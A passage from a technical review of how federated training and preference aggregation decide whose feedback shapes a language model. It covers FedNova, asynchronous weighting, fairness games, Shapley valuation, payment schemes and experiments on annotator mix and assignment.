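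$$x_{t+1} - x_t = \Big(\sum_j p_j \tau_j\Big) \sum_i p_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\tau_i}$$

The factor in brackets is the same for everyone and keeps training from slowing down. In the one-number example, dividing the company's update by four makes it almost equal to the community organisation's, and the value settles at about 0.496.

Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 16 simulated contributors that took between 16 and 408 steps per round. Accuracy was 66.3% with FedNova and 60.7% with FedAvg. When contributors used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, accuracy was 73.3% with FedNova and 65.3% with FedAvg. The test photographs came from the whole dataset, so the results measure the merged model's overall accuracy and don't show which contributors gained.

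Both the weight formula and the correction work best when local training is short. In the quadratic case, $\tau$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ move a contributor's model a fraction $1 - (1-\eta)^{\tau}$ of the way to that contributor's optimum, so steps taken near the optimum add almost nothing. The table applies this expression to the running example, where one pass over the data in batches of 50 takes the company 1,600 steps, the university 300 and the community organisation 100. Weights are listed in that order.

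| Learning rate | Community organisation's progress to its own optimum per round | Effective weights under FedAvg (%) | Effective weights under FedNova (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 96.0 / 3.6 / 0.4 | 78.9 / 15.8 / 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 93.6 / 5.7 / 0.7 | 69.2 / 22.5 / 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 82.1 / 14.6 / 3.3 | 38.7 / 36.8 / 24.5 |

At the lowest learning rate, the squared-volume rule is nearly exact, and FedNova nearly restores the 80/15/5 split. At the highest rate, the company reaches its own optimum early in each round. FedAvg then comes close to the nominal weights, while FedNova overcorrects badly because it divides the company's update by 1,600 steps, most of which changed nothing. The proof that FedNova works assumes a small learning rate, so this result doesn't contradict it. A consortium should therefore find out how far its local training goes before relying on either column.

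The choice of optimiser also matters. Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers, which rescale each parameter's steps using past gradients. Wang and colleagues left these for future work, but Sun and Tao (2026) show in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* that local rescaling can bias the average even when everyone takes the same number of steps. They simulated 20 problems with 12 equally weighted contributors, each taking one step per round. When each contributor scaled its steps by the curvature of its own loss, 45% of the initial gap to the best shared model remained on average after 100 rounds. With a common scaling, the gap closed completely.

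FedNova also relies on contributors being honest, because they either report their step counts or do the division themselves. If the company took 1,600 steps and reported 400, its updates would count four times as much as they should.

### Contributors that drop out or never join

Rescaling updates does not help a contributor that sends none. If the community organisation can take part in only one round out of four, its average influence is about a quarter of what the rule is meant to give it. The standard remedy, which Sun and Tao describe, is to divide a contributor's weight by its probability of taking part, so that the organisation counts four times as much when it takes part. This works only if the server knows that probability and it is above zero.

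Absences from training rounds are often not random, as with the phones that charge at different hours. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) notes that organisations are usually more reliable because they train in data centres and can join every round. This is probably truer of the company and the university than of a small community organisation.

Other contributors cannot take part at all. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Unbiased Gradient Aggregation and Controllable Meta Updating*, point out that cheap phones seldom have the computing power to train a model. The model therefore learns mainly from the owners of expensive phones, although cheap phones are usually more common. The requirements are much higher for language models. According to *Vision Paper* (2026), each contributor to a model with 70 billion parameters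 would have to send about 280 gigabytes per round at full precision. Contributors can instead train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, which cuts the traffic about 2,000-fold for a model with 7 billion parameters, but they still need hardware that can run the model itself.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the server take an extra training step after each round, on a small dataset chosen to represent the people the model should serve. This could restore the preferences of people whose devices can't train. But it also gives whoever chooses the dataset a direct way to steer the model, and that influence would not be visible in any formula for contributors' weights.

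### When fast contributors upload more often

In asynchronous training, the server updates the shared model as soon as one contributor's update arrives, or after it has collected a few, instead of waiting for everyone to finish a round. Suppose each upload contains the same number of local steps and the company uploads four times as often as each of the others. With equal data, the weights are 4:1:1 again. FedNova can't correct this, because every upload has the same step count.

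*Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem and proposes a remedy called ACE. The server stores the latest update from every contributor. When a new update arrives, it replaces that contributor's previous one, and the server averages all the stored updates again. Each contributor therefore has only one update in the average, however often it sends new ones.

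The drawback is that a contributor's last update still influences the model after the contributor has left. A variant called ACED therefore ignores updates older than a set limit. In a test with 100 simulated contributors, up to 70% of whom dropped out halfway through, limits of 10 to 50 server updates worked well. A much shorter limit favoured fast contributors, and a much longer one filled the average with outdated updates. A contributor that takes longer than the limit to send an update has no weight until it sends a new one. Chang and colleagues measured only the shared model's accuracy.

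Wang, Gao and Wang (2026), in *AlignFed*, address the dominance of fast contributors in language models specifically. Their server gives each update a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma s_i} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{u_i + 1}} \cdot \frac{1}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of new model versions since the contributor downloaded its copy, $\gamma$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, $u_i$ is the number of updates the contributor has already sent, and $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert$ is the size of the update after some adjustment. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last factor gives larger updates less weight, which also limits what a contributor can gain from extra local steps.

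The middle factor, the fairness term, only partly offsets the advantage of speed. A company that has uploaded four times as often as each of the others gets about half the weight per upload, so it still has twice the total influence of each. The freshness factor works against slow contributors. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, an update that is five versions old has only 37% of the weight of a fresh one. This outweighs the fairness term, and the company's advantage grows to more than five to one, compared with four to one if the server had ignored both factors.

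The published method also includes a puzzling step. Before weighting the updates, the server subtracts the average update of all contributors that started from the same version. If the server then weighted those contributors equally, their adjusted updates would cancel exactly and the model would not change.

The measured gains are small. Wang, Gao and Wang fine-tuned Llama3-8B on mathematics, programming and general instructions. With AlignFed added to an existing method, accuracy in mathematics was 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for the method's usual asynchronous version and 50.7% for its synchronous one. When they added AlignFed to plain FedAvg, the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from 37.9% to 37.1%. They did not test the fairness term separately or report results for individual contributors, so the experiments can't show whether slow contributors gained any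 influence.

### Equal weight per example or per contributor

Correcting for speed doesn't settle what the weights should be. As Sun and Tao explain, weights proportional to data volume give every example equal influence, while uniform weights give every contributor equal influence. The community organisation would get the 5% described earlier under the first scheme and a third under the second. With a third, each of its comparisons counts sixteen times as much as one of the company's. Neither scheme gives each person equal weight. Fairness objectives are another approach, which adjusts weights according to how well the model serves each contributor.

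Designers can choose how to weight contributors without noticing it. FedNova is designed to weight contributors in proportion to their data volume, whereas ACE and AlignFed both start from an objective that weights all contributors equally. If the consortium replaced FedNova with ACE just to cope with slow uploads, it would also raise the community organisation's intended weight from 5% to a third.

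### The missing test on preferences

All the experiments above measure accuracy or training loss. No published experiment appears to give one contributor more local steps than the others on preference data and then measure whose preferences the merged model follows.

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether contributors with more compute have more influence. Five simulated contributors, each with 120 comparisons, trained a small 82-million-parameter language model using a federated version of DPO. Raising the number of local steps per round from one to six brought training much closer to convergence. But all five contributors always took the same number of steps, and Jiang measured only the loss and the size of its gradient, which can't show whose preferences prevailed. In one experiment, Nourzad and colleagues made contributors unequal by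 giving half of them a different reward model, rather than different amounts of compute.

*Vision Paper* predicts that when contributors disagree about the same pair of responses, their updates may point in opposite directions and the merged model may satisfy none of them well. The theory of local steps suggests that the fastest contributor would be the least dissatisfied. A small model would be enough to test this. Three contributors could label the same pairs, with one always preferring the response that the other two reject and taking four times as many steps as each of them. If the formula for short local training holds, the merged reward model should give that contributor's preferred response about a 67% chance of winning, compared with 33% if only nominal weight matters.

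## What theory says about fairness between large and small contributors

Most theory on how much weight each contributor should get comes from federated learning, where contributors mainly want accurate predictions on their own data. Researchers in that field usually judge fairness by comparing each contributor's error under the shared model with the other contributors' errors or with its own contribution.

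### Equal errors or earned ones

*Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) describes two pairs of hospitals. In one pair, a hospital has little data because it is poor, perhaps after a long history of discrimination. A shared model with a higher error for this hospital than for its rich partner adds to that disadvantage, so egalitarian fairness requires roughly equal errors. Donahue and Kleinberg add that the poorer hospital might even deserve the lower error, as partial compensation.

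In the other pair, both hospitals have similar resources, but one spent far more of its budget on collecting good data. If both hospitals got equal errors, that effort would go unrewarded. Contribution-proportional fairness would give the hospital that contributed more a more accurate result.

Besides desert, proportionality can be defended as a way to attract and keep valuable contributors. In their survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) warn that a server that treats everyone equally, whatever they contribute, will find it harder to attract high-quality contributors. If the company left the consortium, the university and the community organisation would have a model trained on only a fifth of the data. So even someone who cared only about those two would have a reason to offer the company a better deal.

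Both arguments depend on facts that a count of comparisons doesn't show. The company's 80,000 comparisons may reflect a large annotation budget more than special effort, while the community organisation's 5,000 may have taken its members many unpaid evenings. The count may also be wrong. *FedRandom* (2026) points out that FedAvg relies on the dataset sizes that contributors report.

### A model in which contributors can leave

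Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out when contributors would rather train alone. In the simplest version, each contributor wants to estimate one number, such as how cautious its members think medical answers should be. The true values have variance $\sigma^2$ across contributors. Each sample measures its contributor's true value with random noise of variance $\mu$.

A contributor with $n_j$ samples that works alone has an expected squared error of $\mu/n_j$. If a group with $N$ samples in total averages its members' estimates, weighted by sample count, contributor $j$'s expected error is

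$$\text{err}_j = \frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2\, \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} n_i^2 + (N - n_j)^2}{N^2}$$

The noise term shrinks as the group gains data. The disagreement term measures how much a contributor loses by sharing a model with people who want something else, and it is largest for contributors who supply little of the data.

The table gives the three organisations 80, 15 and 5 samples and sets $\sigma^2$ to 1. Multiplying $\sigma^2$ and all the sample counts by 1,000 would leave every error unchanged, so these small numbers can represent the consortium's real ones.

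| Noise | Contributor | Alone | One model for all three | One model without the company | A personal average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Company | 1.25 | 1.07 | – | 1.05 |
| 100 | University | 6.67 | 2.37 | 5.13 | 2.08 |
| 100 | Community organisation | 20 | 2.57 | 6.13 | 2.41 |
| 10 | Company | 0.125 | 0.165 | – | 0.118 |
| 10 | University | 0.667 | 1.465 | 0.625 | 0.488 |
| 10 | Community organisation | 2 | 1.665 | 1.625 | 0.911 |

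At noise 100 the samples are so unreliable that everyone gains from sharing. At noise 10 the company and the university know their own preferences fairly well, and both do better alone than in the group of three. The university does better still if it shares a model with only the community organisation. This pairing is also the community organisation's best option if the partners must share one model. The company therefore leaves, and the other two continue to share a model.

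In an example from Donahue and Kleinberg with the same outcome, three contributors have 5, 5 and 25 samples at noise 10, and the only stable arrangement leaves the largest contributor by itself. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) reaches a related result in a different model, where contributors with similar data quality join as a group.

Both fairness standards have exact definitions in this framework. A group is $\lambda$-egalitarian if no member's error is more than $\lambda$ times another's. It is $\alpha$-proportional if, whenever $n_i \leq n_j$,

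$$\text{err}_i \leq \alpha \cdot \frac{n_j}{n_i} \cdot \text{err}_j$$

Under strict proportionality, the community organisation, which has a sixteenth of the company's samples, would have sixteen times the company's error. When $\alpha$ is below 1, smaller contributors have less error than this rule implies.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if the largest contributor has at most $c\mu/\sigma^2$ samples, no member's error can be more than $2c+1$ times another's. The worst case is a group of two in which one contributor is far larger. The large contributor, with $n$ samples, has an error close to $\mu/n$, which is what it would get alone. The small one effectively uses the large one's model, so its error is about $\mu/n + 2\sigma^2$. Dividing the small contributor's error by the large one's gives the bound. At noise 100, the bound is 2.6 and the actual ratio of the community organisation's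 error to the company's is 2.4. At noise 10, the bound is 17 and the ratio is 10.

Their other main result is that $\alpha$ is never above 1 in a group that shares one model and that no member would leave to train alone. This is because a large contributor with enough data to push $\alpha$ past 1 already prefers to leave. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.42 at noise 100. At noise 10, the university's error is 8.9 times the company's, although the company has only 5.3 times as many samples, so $\alpha$ is 1.66 and the group breaks up. A large contributor in a voluntary group can therefore fairly complain that it gets less accuracy per sample than its partners, but it still gains by staying.

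### What the threat to leave is worth

At noise 100, all three contributors want a deal, so the dispute is about its terms. If the company left, its own error would rise from 1.07 to 1.25, while the errors of the other two would more than double. If the community organisation left, the company's error would rise only to 1.10. The company can therefore credibly threaten to leave, which gives it bargaining power that the aggregation rule does not include.

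The argument that large contributors need a reward for staying supports giving the company about 68% of the weight in this example, not the 80% that its data share would give it. The same error calculation, applied to other weights, shows that the company gains from staying as long as it keeps about 68%, if the other two contributors divide the rest in proportion to their data.

The smaller organisations would gain little from the concession. The university's error would fall from 2.37 to 2.14 and the community organisation's from 2.57 to 2.46. Equal weights would satisfy egalitarian fairness perfectly, since all three would have an error of 3.77. But each would be worse off than under weighting by data, because a third of the average would come from five noisy samples.

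The last column of the table covers the case where each contributor chooses its own weights for averaging everyone's estimates. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that no contributor can then do better in a smaller group. However, this requires giving up a single model that answers everyone alike.

Another option is to reward effort with money rather than accuracy or influence. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies contributors who each want to reach a target accuracy at the lowest cost to themselves. Without coordination, a stable outcome may not exist, and even the best one can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation. The paper's remedy includes paying each contributor exactly what its samples cost, which leaves it no reason to misreport. A consortium could refund the company's annotation bill and set the weights on other grounds,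 but someone would have to fund the refund.

### Objectives that favour the badly served

Older methods build fairness into the training objective. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) compares several of them. If $f_i$ is contributor $i$'s loss and $p_i$ its data share, FedAvg minimises $\sum_i p_i f_i$. Agnostic federated learning, from 2019, minimises the largest $f_i$, so only the worst-served contributor counts. The q-FFL method, published soon afterwards, minimises $\sum_i p_i f_i^{q+1}$, which in effect gives each contributor a weight proportional to $p_i f_i^q$. Setting $q$ to 0 gives FedAvg, and very large values approach agnostic federated learning.

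If the shared errors at noise 100 were training losses, a $q$ of 2 would cut the company's weight from 80% to 44% and raise the community organisation's from 5% to 16%. These weights would change as the losses changed. Zhang and colleagues warn that a contributor with few samples gives only a rough estimate of its own loss. A method that concentrates on the worst-served contributor may therefore fit noise when that contributor has few samples, as the community organisation does.

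Zhang and colleagues' own method, PropFair, maximises $\sum_i p_i \log(M - f_i)$, where $M$ is a constant. The aim is a model that no change could improve, judged by the weighted average of the contributors' percentage gains and losses. For example, if two contributors have equal shares, a change that helps one by 2% and harms the other by 1% counts as an improvement. Under standard conditions this is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

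PropFair assigns everyone the same failure point, $M$, so it does not account for some contributors being able to leave more easily than others. If a consortium replaced $M$ with each contributor's error when working alone, each contributor's weight would be inversely proportional to its gain from the deal. At noise 100, the company gains 0.185, the university 4.3 and the community organisation 17.4. Starting from the ordinary average, the company would get about 95% of the weight even if every $p_i$ were equal. Nash's solution splits the gains fairly given the parties' alternatives, but it does not correct for any injustice in how those alternatives arose.

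### Weight by marginal contribution

Much recent work replaces data counts with the Shapley values mentioned earlier. For a utility function $v$ that scores the model trained by any group $S$ of the $n$ contributors, contributor $i$'s value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) restates the classic theorem that this is the only valuation that satisfies four axioms, one of which requires that contributors with equal effects get equal credit. The axioms don't determine $v$, so somebody has to choose it.

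*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (Kuznetsov and Wang, 2026) uses Shapley values to weight contributors' updates. In each round, the server trains a copy of the model on its own validation data and uses the resulting update as a reference. A group of contributors scores higher the closer its average update is to that reference. The server calculates Shapley values from these scores, adds them up over the rounds, sets negative totals to zero and uses the results as weights. In tests with 100 simulated contributors classifying photographs, 20 or 50 of the contributors systematically mislabelled theirs. The method was more accurate than the others tested and gave the mislabellers much less weight.

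Honest disagreement would trigger the same defence, because the server cannot distinguish a contributor with opposite values from one that is corrupting its labels. Suppose the company's update moves the model one unit towards caution and the community organisation's moves it one unit the other way. If the validation data come from the company, the reference is also one unit towards caution. Under Kuznetsov and Wang's formula, the company alone scores 1, the community organisation alone scores 0.2, and both together score 0.5, the same as no update at all. The Shapley values are +0.4 and −0.4, so the company gets all the weight. If the validation data come from the community organisation instead, it gets all the weight. If they come from both, whoever sets the proportions determines the compromise.

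Researchers still tend to assume this problem away. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), from November, simply gives the server a "trusted, representative validation set".

Even with fixed validation data, whoever runs the calculation has considerable freedom in how to score contributions. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, changed details of the scoring that have no effect on the final model. In a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of very small groups of records could move the median record's payout by about five times the average payout. They also give efficient algorithms for finding the scoring rule that most favours a chosen set of contributors. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that noise in the validation set pushes Shapley values towards zero.

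The evidence on preference data is less reassuring than it first looks. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of nine sources of preference data. This would normally take 511 training runs, one for each combination of sources. The paper shows that nine runs are enough in theory, because the sources' effects on the log-probabilities add together, and in its tests the approximation error was at most twice the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The sources' values were broadly consistent across three different reward models used as judges. But all three judged general response quality, and the nine sources came from one dataset, split by where the prompts originated. The test shows that similar judges agree, but it would be much harder to get the company and the community organisation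 to agree on a judge.

### Paying for weight

A consortium could also charge for influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, analyse a provider that aligns one model for several groups. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximises the total reported value, weighted by group size, minus a KL penalty or a similar one. It then charges each group for the loss that its participation causes the others:

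$$\text{payment}_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with everyone})$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the provider's objective without group $i$'s own value. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the company values its preferred answer at 80 and the other two together value theirs at 20. The model gives the company's answer, and the company pays 20. The other two pay nothing because neither changed the outcome.

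If the provider charges nothing, a group that sees some value in every response can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite one. With the payments, honesty about both size and preferences is each group's best strategy whatever the others do, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. (That is a weaker promise than it sounds, since the group might still do better with a model of its own.)

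Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B with one group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. A group that exaggerated its size or preferences got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than it gained. Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for every group. The payment rule also doesn't extend to objectives that protect the worst-off group, so a consortium that chose such an objective couldn't simply add the payments to it.

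An obvious objection is that such a scheme sells influence. Sun and colleagues limit this by putting all reward models on a common scale, so a group can't bid more per member just because it is rich. But the guarantee that groups will report honestly assumes that money matters equally to everyone. If a pound matters half as much to the company as the scheme assumes, the company's best strategy is to report twice its real size and pay the charge. The community organisation could not afford to do the same. The payment also goes to the provider, so the losing groups receive no compensation.

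In the scheme's defence, a company that can exaggerate for free will probably do so, and a charge at least makes it bear the cost. This argument is good in the setting Sun and colleagues have in mind, where departments of one company or hospitals in one city share core values but differ in emphasis. It is much less convincing when the losing contributors think the model is giving the public bad advice.

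### From accuracy to values

Donahue and Kleinberg's formula can describe a conflict of values, with $\sigma^2$ as the disagreement and $\mu$ as the uncertainty about what each contributor's own members want. Extra labels reduce the uncertainty but not the disagreement. With no uncertainty, the three organisations would have errors of 0.065, 1.365 and 1.565 in a shared model and zero in models of their own, so none would gain accuracy by sharing. The $2c+1$ bound also grows without limit as the uncertainty falls, so it protects small contributors least when each contributor's preferences are known exactly.

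The argument from effort also changes when labels record preferences. In the accuracy setting, the company's data cut the community organisation's error, and it seems reasonable to reward the company for that. But labels that only record how cautious the company wants medical answers to be don't help an organisation that wants something else. Real preference data contain both kinds of label, since many comparisons depend on whether an answer is correct or readable. Weighting contributors in proportion to their data is easier to defend for those comparisons than for ones where contributors want different things, but a single weight per contributor applies equally to both.

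The formula also averages errors over contributors drawn from the whole population. Donahue and Kleinberg note that a contributor far from the average may do much worse. If the community organisation's true value lies two standard deviations from the mean, its expected error at noise 100 is 5.27, compared with the average of 2.57. It would still gain by joining, because its error would be 20 if it worked alone, so its decision to stay wouldn't show how badly the shared model served it.

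Leaving also has different consequences when the model answers the public. In the accuracy setting, a contributor that leaves uses its own model. A community organisation that left the consortium might get a model that reflects its values but that few people use, while its neighbours kept getting the company's answers. Its threat to leave would then be weaker than one would infer from the error figures, and the company's could be stronger if most users would follow it. Personal averages don't solve this either, because the community organisation may care about what the model tells everyone else.

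## Experiments that vary whose feedback is used

The theory of pooled training predicts that a group's preferences have less influence on the model as its share of the labels shrinks. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times on feedback from different mixes of people. They can also keep every group's share fixed and change something else, such as how they combine conflicting ratings or which people rate which answers. The results so far suggest that share matters, but that whoever runs the collection and training can sometimes change the model more through these other choices than by changing shares.

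### A shrinking minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, compare the policy that several groups share with the one a group would get if developers trained a model on its preferences alone. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the feedback, they prove that its loss from sharing is at least

$$\frac{C}{\beta^2}\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

The loss is in units of the group's own reward model, after the KL penalty. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choices, and $C$ combines constants that depend on the model.

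The proof starts from the weighted average that pooled training fits. As a group's share shrinks, this average moves further from the group's own choices, and the shared reward model moves further from the one the group would have had. The loss grows with the square of that distance. The published proof omits the square in its last step. Restoring it gives a bound proportional to $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is lower but still grows as the share shrinks.

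If the university and the community organisation want the same thing, they form a bloc with 20% of the feedback. The published bound puts their minimum loss at four times the company's, and the corrected bound puts it at sixteen times. Neither bound shows how large the losses are in practice, because $C$ shrinks with the smallest probability that the policy gives any response, and for long texts that probability is close to zero. The paper calls the theorem an impossibility result, but it mainly shows that the group with less feedback loses more.

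The experiments are more informative about the effect of group size. In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on film reviews. 80% of the preference data favoured positive text and 20% favoured short text. The model learned to write very positive text, but it wrote at greater length than the minority wanted. The two preferences hardly conflict, since a text can be both short and positive, so satisfying the minority would have taken little from the majority.

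Their larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposed preferences. In one dataset, the majority wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the minority wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In the second, the groups disagreed over whether answers should be concise or thorough, and in the third, over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. The researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority annotators and trained a single reward model on each mix. After training the language model, they used GPT-4 to judge how often its answers beat the original model's by each group's standard.

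| Majority to minority | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority | Win rate, PhD-level group | Win rate, thorough group | Win rate, unfriendly group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 44.0% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The accuracy columns are for the reading-level dataset, where guessing would score 50%. The minority's accuracy falls by 21.6 points between 1:1 and 2:1, but by only another 6.8 between 2:1 and 10:1. The theory of pooled labels explains this better than the smooth bound does. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, and where two groups consistently disagree, any clear majority determines which one does. A contributor can therefore decide the ranking with a share well below the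 company's 80%.

As the volume of majority feedback relative to minority feedback rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the majority's win rates changed by less than a point in all three datasets, while the minority's fell by 7 to 8 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so any single win rate could be off by about 14 points either way. The minority's decline is believable mainly because it appears in all three datasets.

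Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy first sorts annotators into groups by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating. At each step of policy training, it then trains the policy for the group with the lowest expected reward. Under this method, the minority's win rates were between 55.6% and 60.0%, higher than the majority's in two of the three datasets.

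However, the paper describes sorting annotators from two groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the method's advantage for the second group is 2 to 8 points. The paper does not show whether the sorting would still find five dissenters among 60 annotators. A consortium that records which organisation supplied each comparison could skip the sorting, but the community organisation's reward model would still have to learn from a small dataset.

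### Equal shares, different rules

Simulated annotators with opposite instructions disagree more neatly than people do. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts about gender, scoring each response from one to five on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

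Groups rated the same material differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

Ali and colleagues tested whether these differences affect a model's behavior by training separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They used DPO and repeated the training on seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on the same measure than models trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than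 models trained on men's.

When groups supply equal amounts of feedback, whose feedback is used matters, but only modestly. The effect may be small partly because members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A company whose annotators all follow the same guidelines would probably influence a model more than a loose demographic group does.

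The researchers then kept the same raters but combined their ratings in different ways. About three people had rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The table shows how much toxicity changed after training with each method, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average and round to the nearest category | −0.229 |
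| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Using a majority vote instead of every rating makes the reduction in toxicity 8.4 points smaller, about two and a half times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Requiring unanimity makes it 20.3 points smaller, about six times that difference.

Requiring unanimity does worse partly because it leaves less data, since only about 260 of the 1,761 responses had full agreement. The amount of data is a less obvious explanation for the weakness of majority voting, because averaging also leaves one label per response and does nearly as well as keeping every rating. If two people give a response the lowest toxicity rating and a third gives it the highest, a majority vote discards the third rating, while the rounded average moves up one category.

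Other technical decisions had large effects. Reducing the five-point scale to two options cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers and rewards the better ones, reduced it by only 0.020. That gap is four times the difference between women's and men's ratings, although better settings for the weaker method might have narrowed it.

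In the consortium, making the design decisions can give a member more influence over the model than supplying labels. If the company runs the training, the university could replace its entire pool of annotators and change the model less than the company would by choosing a different voting rule. But the experiment doesn't show that these choices favour one group over another. All five rules reduced toxicity, which presumably most participants wanted, and the choice among them determined by how much. When contributors disagree about how the model should change, the choice of rule could decide whose preferences win, but Ali and colleagues did not test that.

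They also didn't ask participants which trained model they preferred. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored all the outputs. Two experts checked 50 responses, and its scores agreed with theirs 85% of the time on average. This supports the toxicity scores reasonably well but the emotional awareness scores less well, because groups evidently have different ideas of what emotional awareness is. Black participants might well find the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware than GPT-4o-mini does. The 4.7-point difference shows that the model changed, but it doesn't show that the model got worse for the people whose feedback it learned from.

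### Steering a model through who rates what

Participants in that study rated responses that the researchers drew at random. Someone who deliberately chose which responses each participant rated could have steered the model without changing any ratings. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) name this practice after the redrawing of electoral districts to change who wins.

Suppose the community organisation supplies two annotators, and each has time to judge one answer. One is strict about medical answers and relaxed about legal ones, and the other is the reverse. If each gets the topic they are strict about, they will probably mark both answers unsafe. If they swap, both answers will probably pass. Either way, each answer gets one honest judgment.

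Liu and colleagues automate this. Their collector has a record of each person's past judgments and can read the new items, but doesn't know how anyone will judge them. It predicts every person's judgment of every item, then picks the assignment of people to items with the highest or lowest predicted total. It can't change how many items each person judges, how many people judge each item, or, in the text experiments, how many judges of each item come from each demographic group. The collector gains only from differences in how people judge different topics. Someone who is strict about everything doesn't help, because they judge the same number of items under any assignment.

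The researchers simulated this with existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items, revealing only the judgments the collector had assigned. For text, they trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to predict whether people judged a chatbot's responses to be safe. They compared the collector's assignment with six random ones that obeyed the same limits.

| Text design | People | Judgments used in training | Change in responses flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
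|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, three judgments each | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, nine judgments each | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

All four estimates are in the intended direction, but they vary widely in size. The 63-point shift is very large, while the effect in the second split is barely distinguishable from zero. With a different language model, Mistral-7B, the shifts in these two splits were 37.0 and 2.4 points. The interval in the last row includes zero, and an earlier comparison for that design, against only two random assignments, gave −5.5 points. The sign changed almost entirely because of the choice of random assignments.

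In the last design, models trained on different random assignments disagreed on 13% of responses on average. This instability matters because even an operator who doesn't want to steer the outcome has to pick one assignment, and that choice can affect many decisions.

The results for video are more consistent. Forty-eight people had rated how hazardous short clips of road traffic looked, and the researchers trained an image model on 864 of those ratings. On a 100-point scale, the collector raised the model's average score by 3.6 points when aiming high and lowered it by 3.5 when aiming low. Neither interval included zero. The share of clips that the model flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points when the collector aimed high and fell by 9.5 when the collector aimed low. With six judges per clip and twice as many ratings, the collector still raised the average score by 3.9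 points or lowered it by 2.5.

The collector's power comes from knowing what each person is strict about. Liu and colleagues measured the gap in average score between the model steered upwards and the one steered downwards. The gap was 2.3 points with 16 past ratings linked to each person, 4.9 with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. It disappeared when they kept each person's history but shuffled which clips it referred to. An annotation platform that keeps long individual records therefore gives its operator much more scope to steer than one that deletes them.

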